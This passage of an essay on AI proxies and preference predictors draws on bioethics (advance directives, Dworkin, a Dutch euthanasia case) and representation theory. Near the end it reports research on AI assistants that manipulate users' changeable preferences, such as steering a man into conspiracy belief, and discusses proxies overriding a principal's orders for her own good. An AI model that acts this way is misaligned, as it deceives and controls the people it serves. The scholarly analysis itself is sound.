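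A correlation can also mislead when circumstances change. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A man might refuse to sign such an order because he fears that the hospital would use it as an excuse to neglect him. A model trained on the records might then predict that he wants resuscitation in all circumstances. If he is later dying in a hospice that he trusts, his reason for refusing no longer applies, but the model cannot detect this.

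A perfect predictor would get that case right by definition. The remaining objection is that reaching the right answer by the wrong method is disrespectful, which is harder to defend. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reply that if Grandpa would not want treatment in a coma with poor prospects, it helps to know that, even if nobody knows why. This seems correct for a family that has to decide quickly.

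Patients can care about how a treatment decision is made, as well as which treatment they get. A woman may want her daughter to decide for her, even if her daughter is likely to get it wrong. Using an accurate prediction of the woman's own choice instead would go against her wishes about who decides. Similarly, a perfect model of a principal's values might predict that the principal would not want anyone to use it.

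### The personalised predictor and its critics

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, tried to meet the objection about evidence by proposing to fine-tune a language model on the patient's own emails, blog posts, medical records and answers to questions about treatment. In their example, S, a married woman of 26, is in a vegetative state six months after a cardiac arrest. She left no directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Most women of her age and background might refuse it, but a model trained on her writing might indicate that she would want it. The model would also predict how strongly she felt and how she would want others to reach the decision.

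The paper drew fifteen responses in the *American Journal of Bioethics* alone. In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin pointed out that the politeness or wording of a question can change a language model's answer. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox worried that the model would default to the most common view in its general training data. Others thought the money would be better spent on helping people write directives.

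In an April 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues treat the first two problems as technical problems for experiments to settle. On directives, they answer that decades of campaigning have had limited success, and that a research review found no evidence that advance care planning makes treatment match people's goals more often. They also think a model could help families understand a patient's reasons. For example, it might show them that in 1990 the patient, John, wrote to a friend whose father had lost his speech after a stroke, and said he would never want to be kept alive like that. The family could then judge how much the remark should count. Relatives and doctors would remain responsible for the decision.

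In a paper published a month later, Marchegiani argues that such a model is either unnecessary or unhelpful. If John's records contain a relevant remark, the family can read it themselves. Fine-tuning discards the remark's date, its recipient and any sign that he was joking or upset, all of which matter in a life-or-death decision. If the records contain nothing relevant, the model will still produce an answer in John's style, filled in from general patterns, and the family may mistake it for his own view. Marchegiani instead proposes a "Patient Preference Retriever", an AI system that would search the records, quote the relevant passages with their dates and sources, and sort them by whether they favor or oppose the treatment.

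The studies in the last section support much of this. Wellyanto and colleagues found that methods that search a person's archive did better on opinions than fine-tuning, and in Li and colleagues' tests an interview on one topic helped little in predicting views on another. But Marchegiani's two cases leave out a common third, in which S never mentioned feeding tubes but made hundreds of small choices that together show how much she valued independence. A family can't easily weigh hundreds of weak clues, and a model might do it better, though nobody has shown this yet. The argument is therefore more convincing against a model that gives only an answer than against one that also produces the evidence, as in the example of John's letter.

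Neither system would provide the authority to make the choice. A remark in an old email is better evidence than a generated sentence because John wrote it himself, but he didn't write it as an instruction to his doctors.

### Tests on people's treatment choices

Despite their doubts, Starke and Jox helped build the first working predictor based on machine learning, though it wasn't a language model. For *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), the team used survey data on 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One version used only demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added more about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%.

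In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, whose answers they generated from the choices of real people with a history of cancer. Each question offered two treatments that differed in expected survival, side effects on daily life and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's answers, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Its accuracy was 53% after seeing five answers and 64% after ten. The test shows that the model can pick up a consistent pattern of trade-offs, but the patients were synthetic, and real people may not have such a pattern.

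*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figure, 86.7%. Fifteen people in Singapore, all aged 40 or over, told an agent built on GPT-4o about their daily lives, their goals for care, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness, and said whether they would want resuscitation in each. After answering, they saw the agent's recommendation and its reasoning, and they agreed with the recommendation in 65 of 75 cases.

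In nine of those 65 cases, however, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen, and the person then changed their mind to agree with it. The agent matched the person's prior choice in 56 of 75 cases, or 75%. Based on Sim and colleagues' record of each decision, giving everyone the majority's answer to each scenario would have matched 53. The sample is too small to show whether the agent's recommendations reflected much about the individuals.

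Those nine cases should not be counted as successful predictions. The agent's reasoning may have helped people see what mattered to them, as good advice does, or its fluent argument may have swayed them on a hard question. Either way, the person gave the final answer, which an unconscious patient cannot do. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* page, which cites the 86.7% figure, now describes the project as a "patient co-pilot" that makes trade-offs explicit and supports people's own deliberation.

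None of these tests involved patients who had lost capacity, although the predictors were designed for them. No test could fully confirm even a perfect predictor in these cases because, as Earp and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can check the prediction with such a patient, and a patient who recovers may no longer think as they did before.

### Which choice the model should predict

The argument's second premise is that the model's answer is what the person would choose. The philosopher Ben Schwan asked whether a predictor should forecast the choice a patient would actually make or the one most consistent with their values. The two can differ, as when a patient is so afraid of needles that they would refuse an intravenous drug even though they badly want to live.

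Earp and colleagues side with the patient's values and do not want a predictor to reproduce choices that come from irrational fear, weakness of will or a passing emotional state. This is sensible when the patient can't be asked, since there is little point in honouring a fear that an unconscious patient no longer feels. But the predictor is then no longer simply predicting what the patient would choose if they were able to. Someone has to decide which fears get in the way of the patient's values and which are part of them. A dread of needles looks like it gets in the way, but a dread of dependence might be either, and even a perfect forecast of behaviour would not settle which.

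What a patient would choose can also depend on when they choose. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which roughly 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. A model of what a patient wanted when they last had capacity may differ from a model of what they would want now, and there may be no fact that shows which one the patient "would choose".

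### The phrase "digital twin"

Earp and colleagues call their predictor a kind of "digital psychological twin". Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, think the phrase makes people trust these systems too much. In engineering, a digital twin is a model that continuously receives data from a physical object, and engineers can measure how closely the two match. A car's dashboard counts as one because sensors keep updating it, but a static three-dimensional model of the car does not, however detailed it is. A language model fine-tuned on old emails is more like the static model.

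Annoni and colleagues consider three things the phrase could mean for a person, concerning the system's outputs, its representation of the person, and conscious experience. They conclude that current systems meet none of them. Their conclusion about outputs may be too strict, at least for style, because friends in Wellyanto and colleagues' game had trouble telling a chatbot from the person it imitated. Such systems match people's choices much less closely than their style.

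Better models might one day deserve the name, but it would still mislead people about the models' authority. Identical twins share their genes and often their upbringing, but that doesn't give one twin the authority to sign a consent form for the other.

### When the principal can answer

Ana is awake and competent, and she has just told her proxy what to do, so there is no need to ask what she would choose. Wilkinson and colleagues note that if a patient with capacity refuses a treatment, giving it anyway is ordinarily wrong and may be assault, however much good it would do. While the needle-phobic patient is unconscious, his family may reasonably set his fear aside and approve the injection. If he is awake, competent and refusing, the doctors can explain, reassure him and offer a tablet, but they can't inject him, even though they know just as much about his values as the family did.

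Ana's panic is like his fear. If she were in a coma, someone managing her money might reasonably disregard how she tends to feel in a crash and follow her long-term aims. Doing the same while she can speak for herself would treat her as if she had lost the capacity to decide.

A perfect forecast of tonight's choice would only repeat her message, so a perfect forecast of tomorrow's choice is the harder case. If it were certain that by morning she would wish she had kept half her shares, the proxy would have a strong reason to tell her so before selling any. Hannah Jones, whose case was widely reported in Britain in 2008, refused a heart transplant as a child, later accepted one, and said at 18 that she was glad she had changed her mind. A correct forecast of this would have been a good reason to keep talking to her. Wilkinson and colleagues think such forecasts could inform judgements about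 a child's best interests, but they do not treat even a child's future preference as a decision already made.

Telling Ana may also change what she does. If she hears that she will regret the sale, she may sell less, and the forecast will have affected the sale through her own decision. Or she may reply that she expects to regret it and wants to sell anyway, because she can't face another night of watching the screen. The proxy then has no further use for the forecast, since she has already considered everything in it.

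A competent person can also give authority to a prediction. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested that people could state in an advance directive whether they would rather have a relative or a statistical predictor decide for them. Some commentators on the personalised predictor proposed that it should draft a directive for the person to correct and approve while they are still well. Once the person signs the directive, it is their own decision, even though the predictor wrote the first draft.

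Ana could do something similar with her shares by writing, "If I'm on a flight and the market falls by a fifth, do whatever you predict I would do." The proxy could then act on its prediction because she had told it to, and it would have to stop as soon as she landed and told it something else.

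## Instructions from a past self

Ana's old rule ends with "whatever I say later", so she wrote it to override the kind of message she sent tonight. Under agency law the clause has no effect, because a competent principal can still give new instructions. But doctors sometimes follow a document that a patient signed years ago even though the patient now seems to want the opposite, and philosophers have argued for forty years about when they should.

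### Margo's directive

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik got to know Margo, a 55-year-old woman with dementia whom he called "undeniably one of the happiest people I have known" (quoted in *Losing persons*). The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made her famous in his book *Life's Dominion* (1993) by imagining that she had signed a document about her future care while still competent. As *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences* recounts, in it she refused treatment for any other serious illness if she developed Alzheimer's disease. If she now caught pneumonia, her doctors would have to choose between following the document and saving a cheerful patient.

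Dworkin thought they should follow the document. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, an entry by his critic Agnieszka Jaworska, explains his distinction between experiential and critical interests. Experiential interests are interests in having good experiences and avoiding bad ones. They last only as long as the person can have the experience, so there is no point in giving a woman the dolls she loved as a child if she would no longer enjoy them. A person has a critical interest in what they value coming about, such as their child's success. A sailor who cares about his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, and others can preserve it for his sake even after he dies.

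If Margo thought that years of dementia would spoil her life as a whole, she would still have a critical interest in avoiding them after she forgot having thought so. Treating her pneumonia would serve her experiential interests, which Dworkin ranked lower. He also thought that treating her would violate her precedent autonomy, which is her right to have the decisions she made while competent govern her later care.

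In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) had already explained why such a right might exist. On what he called the evidentiary view, we respect people's decisions because they usually know best what is good for them. That gives little support to a directive like Margo's, since she had never had dementia when she signed it. But we also let people do things they think are bad for them, such as smoking, so Dworkin looked for another reason. On his integrity view, autonomy lets people shape their whole lives by their own values, including how those lives end.

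The argument covers only decisions the person actually made. Dworkin required evidence of "an actual past decision contemplating the circumstances" the patient is now in. If Margo had signed nothing, her relatives could not invoke precedent autonomy by pointing out that refusing would have been in character.

### The same plea with and without competence

Dworkin tested his view on the case of a Jehovah's Witness, whose faith forbids blood transfusions. The man signs a document telling doctors not to give him blood, even if he asks for it in a moment of weakness. Later he needs blood to survive and pleads for it.

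If the patient is competent when he pleads for blood, Dworkin says the doctors should give it to him, even if everyone is sure that he will be appalled tomorrow. His plea exercises anew the same right he used when he signed the document refusing it. But if an accident has temporarily deranged him and he will be appalled once he recovers, giving him blood would violate his autonomy, even though he is asking for it just as urgently.

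In both versions the man wants the blood now and will regret it later, so neither fact can explain the difference. Dworkin explains it by saying that only the competent man has the capacity to cancel his earlier decision. So even the best-known defender of past instructions would not hold a competent person to one. Unless tonight's crash has left Ana incompetent, his argument supports following her new message.

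### Which present wishes count

Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, argued in 1986 that a treatment decision can affect only the patient's present and future, so doctors should base it on the patient's current interests. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, quotes her view that it is "nonsense" to claim that dignity or privacy affects the well-being of many patients with severely reduced mental abilities. Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, concluded that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten the death of a patient who can still enjoy and take part in life.

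The example of the sailor's boat is a fair answer to the claim that past interests can never matter. It is a less convincing reason to let Margo die, because preserving a boat harms nobody, whereas following her directive would end a life she enjoys.

Dresser also doubted that the patient is always the person who signed. According to one influential theory, links of memory and character make someone the same person over time. If dementia destroys enough of those links, the signer no longer exists, and the directive is one person's order about the treatment of another. Dworkin believed that identity survives even severe dementia, but admitted that many of his conclusions would fail if it did not. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock suggested that the signer might keep something like a property right over a successor who is no longer a person, much as people can decide what happens to their corpses.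 But that comparison leaves out the reason for hesitating to follow the directive, which is that the patient, unlike a corpse, can still be happy or frightened.

Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), thought that Dworkin dismissed patients' present values too readily. Dworkin's notion of the capacity for autonomy combines the ability to hold values with the ability to act on them. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may still care about her family and think it good to help others, yet be too confused to act on these values. Jaworska argued that the woman's present values should still govern, because other people can help her act on them. In later work, Jaworska required only that the patient be able to care about something in a lasting way. Seana Shiffrin went further and argued that even the ability to make choices and exert one's will deserves protection.

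Franklin-Hall tests each value separately. His example is Ms. Bell, who has dementia and happily gives away heirlooms she once wanted to keep in the family. If she can still understand why she wanted to keep them, then giving them away shows that she has changed her mind. If she can't, her old view remains her last real judgment about them, and it has some bearing on what is good for her even while she decides other things for herself. Franklin-Hall is writing about her well-being and sets aside who has the right to decide, but his test distinguishes values a person has given up from values lost to illness.

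If Ana remembers the rule, understands why she wrote it, and can say why she rejects it tonight, by this test she hasn't lost a value that the proxy needs to protect.

### The Russian and his wife

People can also lose an ideal without any illness. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

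In middle age he does change his mind, and tells her he releases her from the promise. Like Ana's proxy, she now has an old instruction, a new one that contradicts it, and the power to block what he wants.

Parfit notes that most of us think a person of sound mind can always release someone from a promise made to them. The wife can accept this and still consider herself bound only if the man asking is, in some sense, not the man she promised. Parfit thinks this may be the case. On his Complex View, the important part of identity over time is a set of psychological connections, such as memory, character and intention, which can be stronger or weaker. When they are weak enough, we can speak of an earlier and a later self. The wife made her promise to the earlier self, and the later one can't cancel it, just as nobody can release her from a promise she made to a friend, now dead, to help his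 children.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, found a flaw in this. Parfit also holds that people can bind only themselves by a promise. If the middle-aged husband is a different self, then the young man was giving away someone else's inheritance. Beck adds that about twenty years will have changed the wife too, so she may be a later self who never promised anything. And the husband has lost his socialism but not all of his memories and character, so he should keep at least some of his power to release her.

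The objection about the inheritance is hard to answer, and it applies to Ana too. If she is the same person who wrote the rule, she can cancel it, and if she isn't, the rule is an earlier person's attempt to control savings that now belong to Ana.

### A directive in a Dutch nursing home

In 2016 a Dutch geriatrician, Marinou Arends, ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with severe dementia, acting on the woman's written request. Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, call the patient Mrs. Cornel. Her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia, and two of her brothers had died of Alzheimer's. When she received the same diagnosis in 2012, she asked in writing for euthanasia once she could no longer live at home with her husband but was "still passably conscious". In January 2015 she changed the wording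 to ask for it "when I deem the time is right". She also signed a clause accepting that a doctor might act on her request even though she might have changed her mind.

In her last year at home, she often told her family that she wanted to die, "but not now", according to *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* (Buijsen, 2022). She entered a nursing home in March 2016. She was calm most mornings, but she cried a lot, hit and bit the staff, and at night banged on doors looking for her husband. About twenty times a day she told the nurses that she wanted to die. Yet when Arends asked her three times whether to help her die, she never said yes. Once she replied that this would be going too far.

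Arends consulted two independent doctors, the care team and the family, who all agreed that Mrs. Cornel was suffering unbearably and that the request applied. She then slipped a sedative into Mrs. Cornel's coffee without telling her what was about to happen. During the final injection Mrs. Cornel half rose, and her son-in-law laid her back while Arends gave the rest of the drug.

The bodies that reviewed the case disagreed about how to read the request. A euthanasia review committee found the two wordings inconsistent and thought Arends should have erred on the side of caution. It also thought she should have stopped when her patient moved. A disciplinary board reprimanded her, and an appeal board reduced this to a warning. She was then prosecuted, the first doctor to be prosecuted under the 2002 law (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2019, *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia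 Act of 2002*). The district court in The Hague acquitted her on 11 September 2019. It reasoned that if the phrase about the right time meant Mrs. Cornel had to confirm the request herself, the document would have been pointless, since she had written it for a time when she couldn't.

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) upheld the acquittal in April and quashed the warning in a separate ruling. A doctor may interpret a written request in light of the patient's circumstances as well as its wording, but the request must specifically cover advanced dementia. The patient must also be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. The doctor must not go ahead if the patient's later words or behaviour show that their condition is not the one the request describes.

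Buijsen reports that the ruling also covers patients whose dementia has left them unable to form a will about euthanasia. If such a patient says "no", the doctor need not automatically treat it as a withdrawal of the request, but still has to take it into account. The patient's words are then evidence of the patient's condition rather than instructions. A proxy that treated a competent principal's words this way would take away the principal's power to give instructions.

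Buijsen thinks the Supreme Court reasoned badly, because it relied on old parliamentary papers and never mentioned fundamental rights. Wijsbek and Nys defend the outcome. They borrow the philosopher Govert den Hartogh's contrast between dementia and the conversion of Saul, the persecutor of Christians who became the apostle Paul. Paul revoked Saul's values, whereas people with dementia only lose sight of theirs. Wijsbek and Nys also point out that Mrs. Cornel's experiential and critical interests both favoured Arends's decision, because she was suffering. Under the Dutch rules, a contented Margo could not have received euthanasia, whatever she had signed.

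The rulings permit doctors to act on such requests but do not require them to, and few do. In 2022, according to *No (true) right to die*, six Dutch patients with advanced dementia received euthanasia based on a written directive, compared with 282 people with dementia who could still ask for it themselves. *Euthanasia in advanced dementia* (2026) examined seven cases in which doctors had followed a directive and seven in which they had not. In both groups, doctors had to weigh the document against what the patient now expressed and how much they seemed to be suffering.

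### Ulysses contracts

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and ignore him if he begs for release. In a Ulysses contract, named after the Latin form of his name, a person asks others to resist a wish that the person expects to have later. Someone with bipolar disorder might write one while well, asking doctors to admit them to hospital if they become manic, even if they refuse at the time. Economists use the broader term "commitment device", which also covers things like a savings account that charges for early withdrawals.

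A rope or a fee can make such an arrangement effective, but it doesn't show that anyone is right to enforce it. Parfit and Dworkin disagree about when enforcement is justified. Parfit says that if I ask you never to give me cigarettes, my begging for one later may not release you, because addiction clouds judgement. He thinks extreme stress or pain can have the same effect. Dworkin thinks people who give in to temptation still exercise their autonomy as long as they have the general capacity to live by their convictions. Ana's fear might therefore leave the old rule in force on Parfit's account, but not on Dworkin's.

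Asking how much the enforcer controls resolves part of the disagreement. A smoker whose friend won't hand over a cigarette can still buy one, but a patient whose doctors refuse a transfusion has no other way to get it. If a proxy openly declined to place Ana's order while she could still log in and sell the shares herself, it would be more like the friend, though it would still breach an agent's duty to obey. If the proxy is her only quick way to reach the market, its refusal forces her to keep to her earlier instructions.

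The stories also suggest what a person should settle before asking others to restrain them. Odysseus named the danger and foresaw his own pleading. His crew could tell without relying on his judgement when the danger had passed, and they untied him soon afterwards. A psychiatric contract can work similarly if it lists the early signs of mania, names who will decide whether they are present, limits the treatment, and lets the person cancel the contract when well.

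Ana's rule meets some of these conditions. She foresaw both the crash and her own change of heart. If she wrote the rule after panicking in an earlier crash, she knew from experience what she was guarding against, as Mrs. Cornel did from watching her mother. But Ana didn't define "a falling market", which could mean a bad afternoon or a two-year slump, or name anyone to judge whether she is panicking. The rule would also stop her from selling if she calmly decided she needed the money for rent. It therefore gives the proxy a good reason to remind her of what she once thought, but not to refuse a competent order. A rule that only delayed a sale until the next day would be easier to defend, because it would do little more than outlast a panic.

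### A trained proxy is a past self too

Even if Ana had never written a rule, her proxy's model would still represent her as she used to be. It learnt from messages she sent and trades she made before tonight, and if its weights are frozen, it has learnt nothing since its last training run. If the proxy follows that model instead of her new order, it is acting for her past self.

Dworkin's argument gives that earlier Ana no authority, because she never decided how the proxy should treat her in a crash. A directive is a dated, signed record of a decision on a particular subject. A trained model blends data from hundreds of ordinary days, and it can be as out of date as an old directive.

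Updating the model more often helps only up to a point. Suppose the proxy rates Ana's caution from 0 to 1 and moves the rating a tenth of the way towards each new choice she makes. If she goes from fully bold to fully cautious, the rating needs seven choices to pass one half. That may take a week for small purchases, but it could take the rest of her life for crashes. If the rating moves halfway each time, one cautious choice on a frightened night brings it to one half. The designer who sets that speed decides how long a change in her choices must last before the proxy treats it as a change of mind.

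### Changed minds, moods and lost competence

Tonight's message could mean that Ana has changed her mind about risk, is in a passing mood, or is no longer competent to decide. The cases above suggest what evidence would help distinguish these possibilities.

| | Changed mind | Passing mood | Lost competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can she explain the old rule and why she rejects it? | Yes | Usually | No |
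| Does the new wish last? | Yes, after the crash too | No, it fades with the crash | It may last or change by the hour |
| Do her other choices change? | Yes, where the same value matters | Little | Yes, and they may contradict one another |
| Which instruction governs? | The new one | The new one, unless she arranged a valid delay | The old one, on Dworkin's view |

Most of this evidence takes time to collect, and there may not be enough time during a crash. Her own explanation is the best evidence available tonight. If she writes that she is retiring next year and can't wait for a recovery, that suggests she has changed her mind, although a frightened person can also come up with good reasons. The proxy does not need to know whether she has changed her mind or is reacting to a mood before it obeys, because a competent person's new instruction governs in either case.

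Mistaking a changed mind for lost competence would be a much more serious error for the proxy. Dworkin suggests that choices "radically discontinuous" with someone's earlier values may be a sign that they have lost the capacity for autonomy. A doctor who has examined a patient with dementia might reasonably treat such choices that way, but it would be dangerous for a proxy with a model of Ana's past to do so, because the more she changed, the less competent she would appear. Li and colleagues' models tended to miss changes of mind. If Ana wants something the model didn't predict, that is a reason to doubt the model before doubting her. Evidence of incapacity should come from elsewhere, such as confusion about what day it is or what shares are.

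### When the proxy changes its principal

A proxy that talks to its principal every day can change her, which a written directive can't do. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with Alice, a woman much like Ana. Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction might follow neither instruction and instead soothe her worries about her health until she no longer minded eating badly. She would end up satisfied, but the Alice who gave the first instruction would be horrified.

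The models of preference learning described earlier assume that a person's values, θ, stay fixed. Carroll and colleagues let them change, and let the AI's actions affect the change. The probability of the next situation and the next values is

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

where *s* is the present situation, θ the person's present values, beliefs and emotions, and *a* the AI's action. The same action can now be good by one θ and bad by another. If no way of acting is best by all the values the person might come to have, the designer has to choose whose judgement counts.

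In one example of what can go wrong, an AI system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates being shown conspiracy material at −100 before he is converted and +100 afterwards. If the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at the time of each showing, the total is −100 after the first showing, 0 after the second and +100 after the third. A system that plans three or more steps ahead to maximize this total will therefore convert him.

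Scoring everything by Bob's initial values would prevent this if he started out sceptical. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learnt his values, it would keep him one and pull him back if he began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the model from time to time may not help, because someone the system has kept from changing will report the same values again.

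They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose, and find a weakness in each.

| Objective | Whose values count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making them easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all their earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock those values in |
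| Natural shifts | Those they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping them do better |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the AI little it can do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for one step only | Can still favour clickbait, and can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it |
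| ParetoUD | All those they might come to have | May allow only inaction |

The last of these requires every possible version of the person to rate the AI's conduct at least as highly as doing nothing. That baseline favors any instruction to do nothing, even though the requirement sounds fair to all of Ana's selves. Frightened Ana would rate a sale above doing nothing, but calm Ana would rate it below, so the proxy would have to keep her shares, as the old rule demands.

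The danger with a personal proxy is that its principal will come to resemble its model of her. If it drafts Ana's messages in the style of her old ones and she approves them because she is busy, the approved drafts become new evidence that she hasn't changed. If it selects her financial news to suit a patient investor, she may become one. In both cases the proxy's predictions would improve because Ana had moved towards them. Carroll and colleagues' paper uses small mathematical examples, which don't show how often this happens. In Sim and colleagues' study, some people switched to the treatment choice that the agent recommended, which hints at the effect. A designer could look for it by sometimes asking Ana what she wants before she sees the proxy's prediction.

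Not all influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues count as influence anything that makes a person's values develop differently than they would have without the AI, which could include good teaching or therapy. Reminding Ana of her rule might also change what she wants, but she can see the reminder and reject it, which she can't do with a selection of news she doesn't know the proxy has made.

### Speaking for the dead

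The dead can't change their minds or correct a proxy that gets them wrong. On 1 May 2025, an Arizona court watched an AI-generated video of Christopher Pelkey, whom Gabriel Horcasitas had shot dead in a road-rage incident in 2021 (Pereira, 2025). In the video, Pelkey's likeness told Horcasitas, "In another life, we probably could have been friends," a line written by Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

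Wales had struggled to write a statement of her own. In an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public (2025), she said she kept hearing her brother's "voice in my head". According to CBS News, the words came easily once she thought about what he would say, because she knew he would have forgiven the man. Her family had asked for the maximum sentence, so the script did not simply express her own wishes. It may have been a very good prediction of what he would have said, since she knew him well.

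But Pelkey had not made the decision that the video presented as his. Dworkin's argument about the sailor's boat gives people a reason to carry out decisions the dead made, not decisions that others compose for them. Forgiveness, like consent, is also something a person has to give, so Wales couldn't forgive Horcasitas on her brother's behalf, even though she could predict that he would.

According to KSL's *He was killed in a road-rage shooting*, the judge told the family that they had let Pelkey speak from his heart "as you saw it", which credits the view to them. But ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* quotes him praising Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" as though Pelkey had expressed it. The judge sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, a year more than prosecutors had sought. Horcasitas's lawyer filed a notice of appeal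 and questioned how far the judge had relied on the video. Wales could have read the same script as her own account of what her brother would have said. The judge would have learnt just as much about Pelkey's character without anyone being able to mistake her words for his.

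## What people want and what is good for them

Suppose Ana's brother, who has never repaid a loan, asks her for another. An accurate model of Ana predicts that she will lend him the money, and that she would do the same after a month's thought, because she would rather lose it than refuse him. Her financial adviser thinks the loan is bad for her. The adviser could be right even though the model is accurate, because the model predicts what Ana wants, which may not be good for her.

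The overrides discussed so far depend on a forecast of what Ana wants, or would want on reflection. A proxy could also disobey her for her own good, but it would then need a view of what is good for her, which even a perfect forecast of her wishes wouldn't provide. The law of powers of attorney treats best interest as a fallback for agents who don't know what the principal expects. Political theorists have often given representatives more freedom than that.

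### Burke at Bristol

In November 1774, Bristol elected two members of Parliament. One thought that voters could give their members binding instructions. The other, Edmund Burke, told voters in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* that a representative owes them his judgement, and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

Burke's first reason was that making laws requires judgement, which members form by hearing the arguments. Voters who issue orders decide before the discussion starts, perhaps three hundred miles away from it. His second was that Parliament serves the whole nation, so Bristol's member should not promote a local interest that plainly conflicts with the common good.

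The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* calls a representative of Burke's kind a trustee, who does what they think is best, as opposed to a delegate, who follows the expressed preferences of the people they represent.

Burke also conceded that if government were simply a matter of will, the voters' will "ought to be superior". How much risk Ana takes with her own savings is largely a matter of will, since two well-informed people can reasonably choose differently. Whether the market will fall further is a matter of judgement, and the proxy may be better at it than she is, but it can give her its opinion and still let her decide.

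### Mandate and independence

Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) examines the dispute between mandate (the delegate's position) and independence (the trustee's). In one example with a single principal, Jones sends someone to a financial conference in his place because he is bad with numbers. Jones himself would give up in frustration and probably make the wrong decision, but his representative has no duty to do the same. The representative can try to do what Jones would want or what is best for him, but shouldn't imitate him.

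Pitkin thought that the meaning of representation rules out both extremes, because a representative who only transmits orders isn't really acting, and one who is persistently at odds with the people represented isn't acting for them. In one of the many positions between these extremes, representatives do what they think their constituents would want until they receive instructions, which they must then obey. A proxy built this way could use its model of Ana while she slept, but would have to sell once she sent her message.

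A representative who departs from people's wishes owes them reasons, and Pitkin wanted citizens to judge representatives by those reasons. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Pitkin never adequately explained how to identify people's objective interests. In Pitkin's reading, Burke saw interests as objective and impersonal. That view fits a port's interest in trade better than Ana's interest in her savings, which depends partly on what she wants the money for.

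### What an elected trustee has and a proxy lacks

An elected representative can't obey all their constituents, because they want different things. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) notes that whole communities have to share one representative, and imagines giving each citizen an AI proxy instead. A proxy with only one principal couldn't justify using its own judgment on the grounds that its constituents disagree.

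Members also deliberate in public. They hear evidence their voters haven't heard, and opponents can challenge their reasons. Ana's proxy would decide alone, in seconds, and could send her anything relevant it had learnt.

Voters can remove a member at an election. Burke went against Bristol's wishes on Irish trade and other matters, and by 1780 he had so little chance of winning there that he withdrew. Ana has more power than a voter in this respect because she can dismiss her proxy at any time. But she lacks the scrutiny that makes removal useful. No rival or newspaper watches her proxy, so she may not notice what it has done. Dismissing it also wouldn't reverse a trade it had made.

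### An experiment with AI trustees

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when language models vote as trustees. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, and four models then voted on policies for each of them. Ten policies were contested, such as more immigration or a higher minimum wage. Experts largely agree on another five, including vaccination and tariffs. Each policy also had a counterpart worded the opposite way.

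As a delegate, a model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored how good each result would be for the person, from 0 to 100, and a formula turned the scores into a vote. One version used a short-term and a long-term score:

U = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

Here α is the weight on the short term, and the trustee votes for whichever result has the higher U. Another version used scores for six five-year periods and discounted the later ones.

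One imaginary voter, Maria, is a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude Sonnet voted against universal healthcare. As her trustee, it gave a yes vote 55 for the short term and 70 for the long term, and a no vote 75 for the short term and 50 for the long term. The trustee votes yes whenever the long term gets more than half the weight.

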